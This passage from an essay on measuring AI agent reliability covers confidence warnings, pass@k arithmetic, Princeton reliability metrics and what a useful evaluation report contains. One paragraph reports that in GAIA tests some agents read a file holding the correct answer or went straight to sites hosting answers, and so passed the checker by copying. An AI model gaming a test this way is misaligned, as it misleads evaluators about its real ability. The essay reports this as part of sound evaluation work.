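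The direction of the error also varies. The agents tested on τ-bench were severely overconfident, but *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) applied four of the Princeton metrics to five OpenAI coding agents on scientific programming tasks and found them heavily underconfident. A user therefore can't correct for overconfidence by subtracting a fixed amount.

Good warnings can make up for many failures. Suppose one agent fails on 50 of 100 tasks but always flags its failures, while another fails on only 20 but never flags them. With the first, the user can accept the 50 right answers and do the other 50 tasks by hand. With the second, the user gets 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, with no indication of which are wrong. If nobody can check the answers, the first agent is much safer.

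If someone can check the results, the choice between the agents depends on how long checking takes. At three hours per task, the first agent leaves 150 hours of work. The second leaves 60 hours of work plus 100 checks, so it saves more time if each check takes less than 54 minutes. Warnings are most useful when checking takes nearly as long as doing the work.

Imperfect warnings also help. If the first agent flags 90% of its failures and mistakenly flags 10% of its successes, 90% of its unflagged answers are correct, compared with 80% of all answers from the second agent.

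In the Princeton tests, the agent reported its confidence only after it had finished. That is early enough for a research question, but too late if the agent has already paid a refund. For actions that are hard to undo, tests should have the agent report its confidence before it acts.

### How far reliability has lagged behind accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues' main finding is that accuracy rose steadily over two years of model releases while overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Across the 15 agents, accuracy on GAIA ranges from 12.9% to 79.2%, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.85.

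The contrast arises partly because the overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety so that good results elsewhere can't hide a rare disaster. The least accurate agent on GAIA already scores 0.71 for consistency, mostly because it fails repeatedly on the same tasks, and 0.86 for robustness, so both measures have much less room to rise than accuracy does. The most accurate agent scores 0.75 and 0.96.

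Most of the difference between these two agents comes from predictability (0.49 and 0.80), and that score depends on accuracy. The tracker measures predictability with the Brier score, calculated here as 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for a success, 0 for a failure). An agent that always claimed 100% confidence would get a predictability score equal to its accuracy, so it could improve that score by answering more questions correctly, without getting any better at warning users.

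The robustness scores may also be too high. Most agents score close to 1 when tools fail, but in the code printed in the paper, the test software itself retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. Since 20% of calls fail at first, only about 2% would reach the agent as failures. Some reworded requests are also easier than the originals. One question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and a supposedly equivalent version names France and Paris.

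The finding is also narrower than it sounds, because the researchers use "reliability" to mean how agents fail and "accuracy" to mean how often they fail. In everyday language, an agent that is right twice in a row on 74% of questions is far more reliable than one that does so on 8%, even though their outcome consistency is the same. A user who reads that reliability has hardly improved might wrongly conclude that new agents fail as often as old ones.

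Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, their summary of the February version, give three reasons they could be wrong. Their choice of metrics is partly subjective. Accuracy could rise so high that it no longer matters what kind of failures remain, although they think this would require 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy for unsupervised, high-stakes work. And although reliability is improving more slowly than accuracy, its progress may not be slow in absolute terms, since a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They doubt progress will be linear, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

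The tracker's latest model dates from May 2026, before GPT-6, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2, and newer results give some reason for optimism. In ThinkingBox, the reliability gap was 66 points for GPT-5.4 but only 25 for GPT-6 Astra. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* also found that more accurate agents were more consistent, though it tested only five. Rabanser and colleagues had found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

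### What a useful report would contain

Nobody choosing an agent needs all twelve metrics, and averaging them can hide the one that matters. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) therefore proposes that testers report each metric separately and set the minimum acceptable results before the runs begin. A company that sets the minimums afterwards can always choose ones that its preferred agent has already met.

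The table combines these proposals with the scores from earlier sections, for an imaginary agent that settles disputed invoices.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Tasks | 200 disputes drawn at random from last quarter's files |
| Settings | The product as customers receive it, with version and date |
| Attempts | 10 per task, all 2,000 counted |
| First-attempt success (pass@1) | 45%, with a 95% interval from 39% to 51% |
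| pass@5 and pass^5, from the same runs | 60% and 30% |
| Spread over tasks | 60 solved every time, 60 half the time, 80 never |
| Warnings | The agent flagged 70% of failures and 10% of successes |
| Checker | A clerk, ten minutes per answer; a second clerk found 4 errors in 100 accepted answers |
| Cost per accepted answer | $1.11 in fees and 22 minutes of checking |

As in customer service, the company can use the spread to decide which kinds of dispute to hand over. The fees are the $0.50 price per attempt divided by 0.45, to include the cost of failed attempts.

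Rabanser and colleagues advise companies to build tests from their own context and data. Drawing the tasks at random matters because a manager who picks them may choose straightforward ones. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that the ranking of agents can change with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the judge. It also recommends testing whether people can recover when an agent that acts on outside systems fails. For the invoice agent, that could mean measuring how long a clerk takes to reverse a wrong payment.

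Settings can matter as much as the model. On Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on a set of scientific programming tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code software than in the researchers' own scaffold. A customer who buys the model inside another product may get a different result from either. The Princeton reliability tests used one scaffold per benchmark and a temperature of zero, so their results don't describe any product as sold.

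The same leaderboard shows why a report should describe the checker. Automatic grading gave Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code 77.8%, and manual grading raised this to 95.5%. Errors can also raise an agent's score. In the GAIA tests, a file containing the right answer was in a folder the agent could open, and some agents went straight to websites hosting the answers. The researchers have since blocked both routes. An agent can pass the checker by copying an answer, but it can't do that when a user asks something new.

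### When another attempt is worth checking

Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, each model attempt costs almost nothing, and the user needs ten minutes to check each answer. If each attempt has a success probability of p = 0.02, the user will spend an average of 500 minutes checking answers to find a correct one, which is more than five hours longer than doing the task by hand.

Each check costs 10 minutes and has a probability p of saving 180, so the model saves time only if

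p > 10 / 180 = 5.6%,

or about one success in 18 attempts. Just above that rate the benefit is tiny and the risk considerable, since about 36% of users would still have no right answer after three hours of checking. Fees raise the threshold. If the user's time is worth $30 an hour and each attempt costs $1, the success rate has to exceed 6.7%. All of this assumes that the check is never wrong.

A model that warns users when it is likely to be wrong can be worth using at a lower success rate. Suppose the model flags 90% of its failures and 10% of its successes, and the user checks only unflagged answers. In 1,000 attempts at p = 0.02, the user would check 116 answers and find 18 right ones. The user would spend 64 minutes checking per success instead of 500, so the model would be well worth using. But these warnings would score 0.90 for discrimination, and no agent's discrimination score was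 above 0.80 on GAIA.

A published pass@1 is not enough on its own for this calculation. If it is 10% because every task has a 10% success rate, retrying until an attempt succeeds takes 100 minutes of checking on average, for a net saving of 80 minutes. If it is 10% because the model always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest, the first attempt saves 8 minutes on average and every further attempt wastes 10.

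A report with several values of pass@k can settle how often to retry. After a failed first attempt, the chance that the second succeeds is

(pass@2 − pass@1) / (1 − pass@1).

The invoice agent settles 45% of disputes on its first attempt. When that fails, the second attempt has only about a 15% chance, because many of the remaining disputes are ones the agent never settles. The third attempt has a 9% chance and the fourth 4%. If a dispute takes a clerk three hours to settle by hand, the clerk should try the agent up to three times first.

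### Costs, retries and better prompts

Testing on this scale can be expensive. TinyFish's *What a benchmark score actually contains* cites an estimate of about $40,000 for 21,730 agent runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, or $1.84 per run. It also mentions single passes over GAIA that cost nearly $3,000 each before savings from reusing text the model had already processed. Five such passes would cost nearly $15,000, not including any tests of rewording or tool failures.

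At $1.84 per run, the 2,000 attempts in the invoice example would cost $3,680. A company about to automate thousands of disputes can easily justify that expense, but a small firm may not be able to. But much of the report costs nothing extra, because all the scores come from the same runs. A developer who can afford only one run can still disclose the settings, the checker and any discarded attempts.

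A more serious problem is that a benchmark may not resemble the user's work. GPT-5.5 scored 0.61 for consistency on GAIA and 0.84 on τ-bench, so a law firm can't tell from either figure what to expect. Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues explain that this definition doesn't yet apply to general agents, because nobody can list in advance everything people will ask of them. A company can come much closer to meeting the definition by testing an agent on a year of past requests and repeating the test when the product or the requests change.

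Some products retry internally and show the user only the final answer. If a model has a 30% success rate and the product allows three independent attempts with a perfect checker, the user gets a right answer 66% of the time. The developer can fairly report 66% as the product's first-attempt success rate, because the user experiences each use as one attempt. The reported time and cost should include the hidden attempts. The developer shouldn't present 66% as the model's own success rate, since a programmer who uses the model directly would get 30%.

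Users also rewrite their prompts after a failure, so their attempts don't all have the same success rate p. Clearer instructions helped the desktop agents described earlier, and a test with fixed prompts misses this benefit. The Princeton metric for rewording can't measure it either, because its maximum score is 1. An agent that did better with the new wording would get the same score as one that did equally well with both wordings.

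Suppose a user starts with a 2% chance of success and each rewrite of the prompt doubles it, up to 32%. The chance of at least one success in five attempts is then 51%, compared with 10% for a fixed prompt. If each rewrite takes five minutes and checking each answer takes ten, the user needs about an hour and a half on average to get a right answer, half the time the task takes by hand. For a user whose rewrites make no difference, the average is more than twelve hours. The doubling is hypothetical, and real users will vary in how much they improve their prompts. A report could measure this by letting typical users rewrite their prompts and recording how many minutes they spend.
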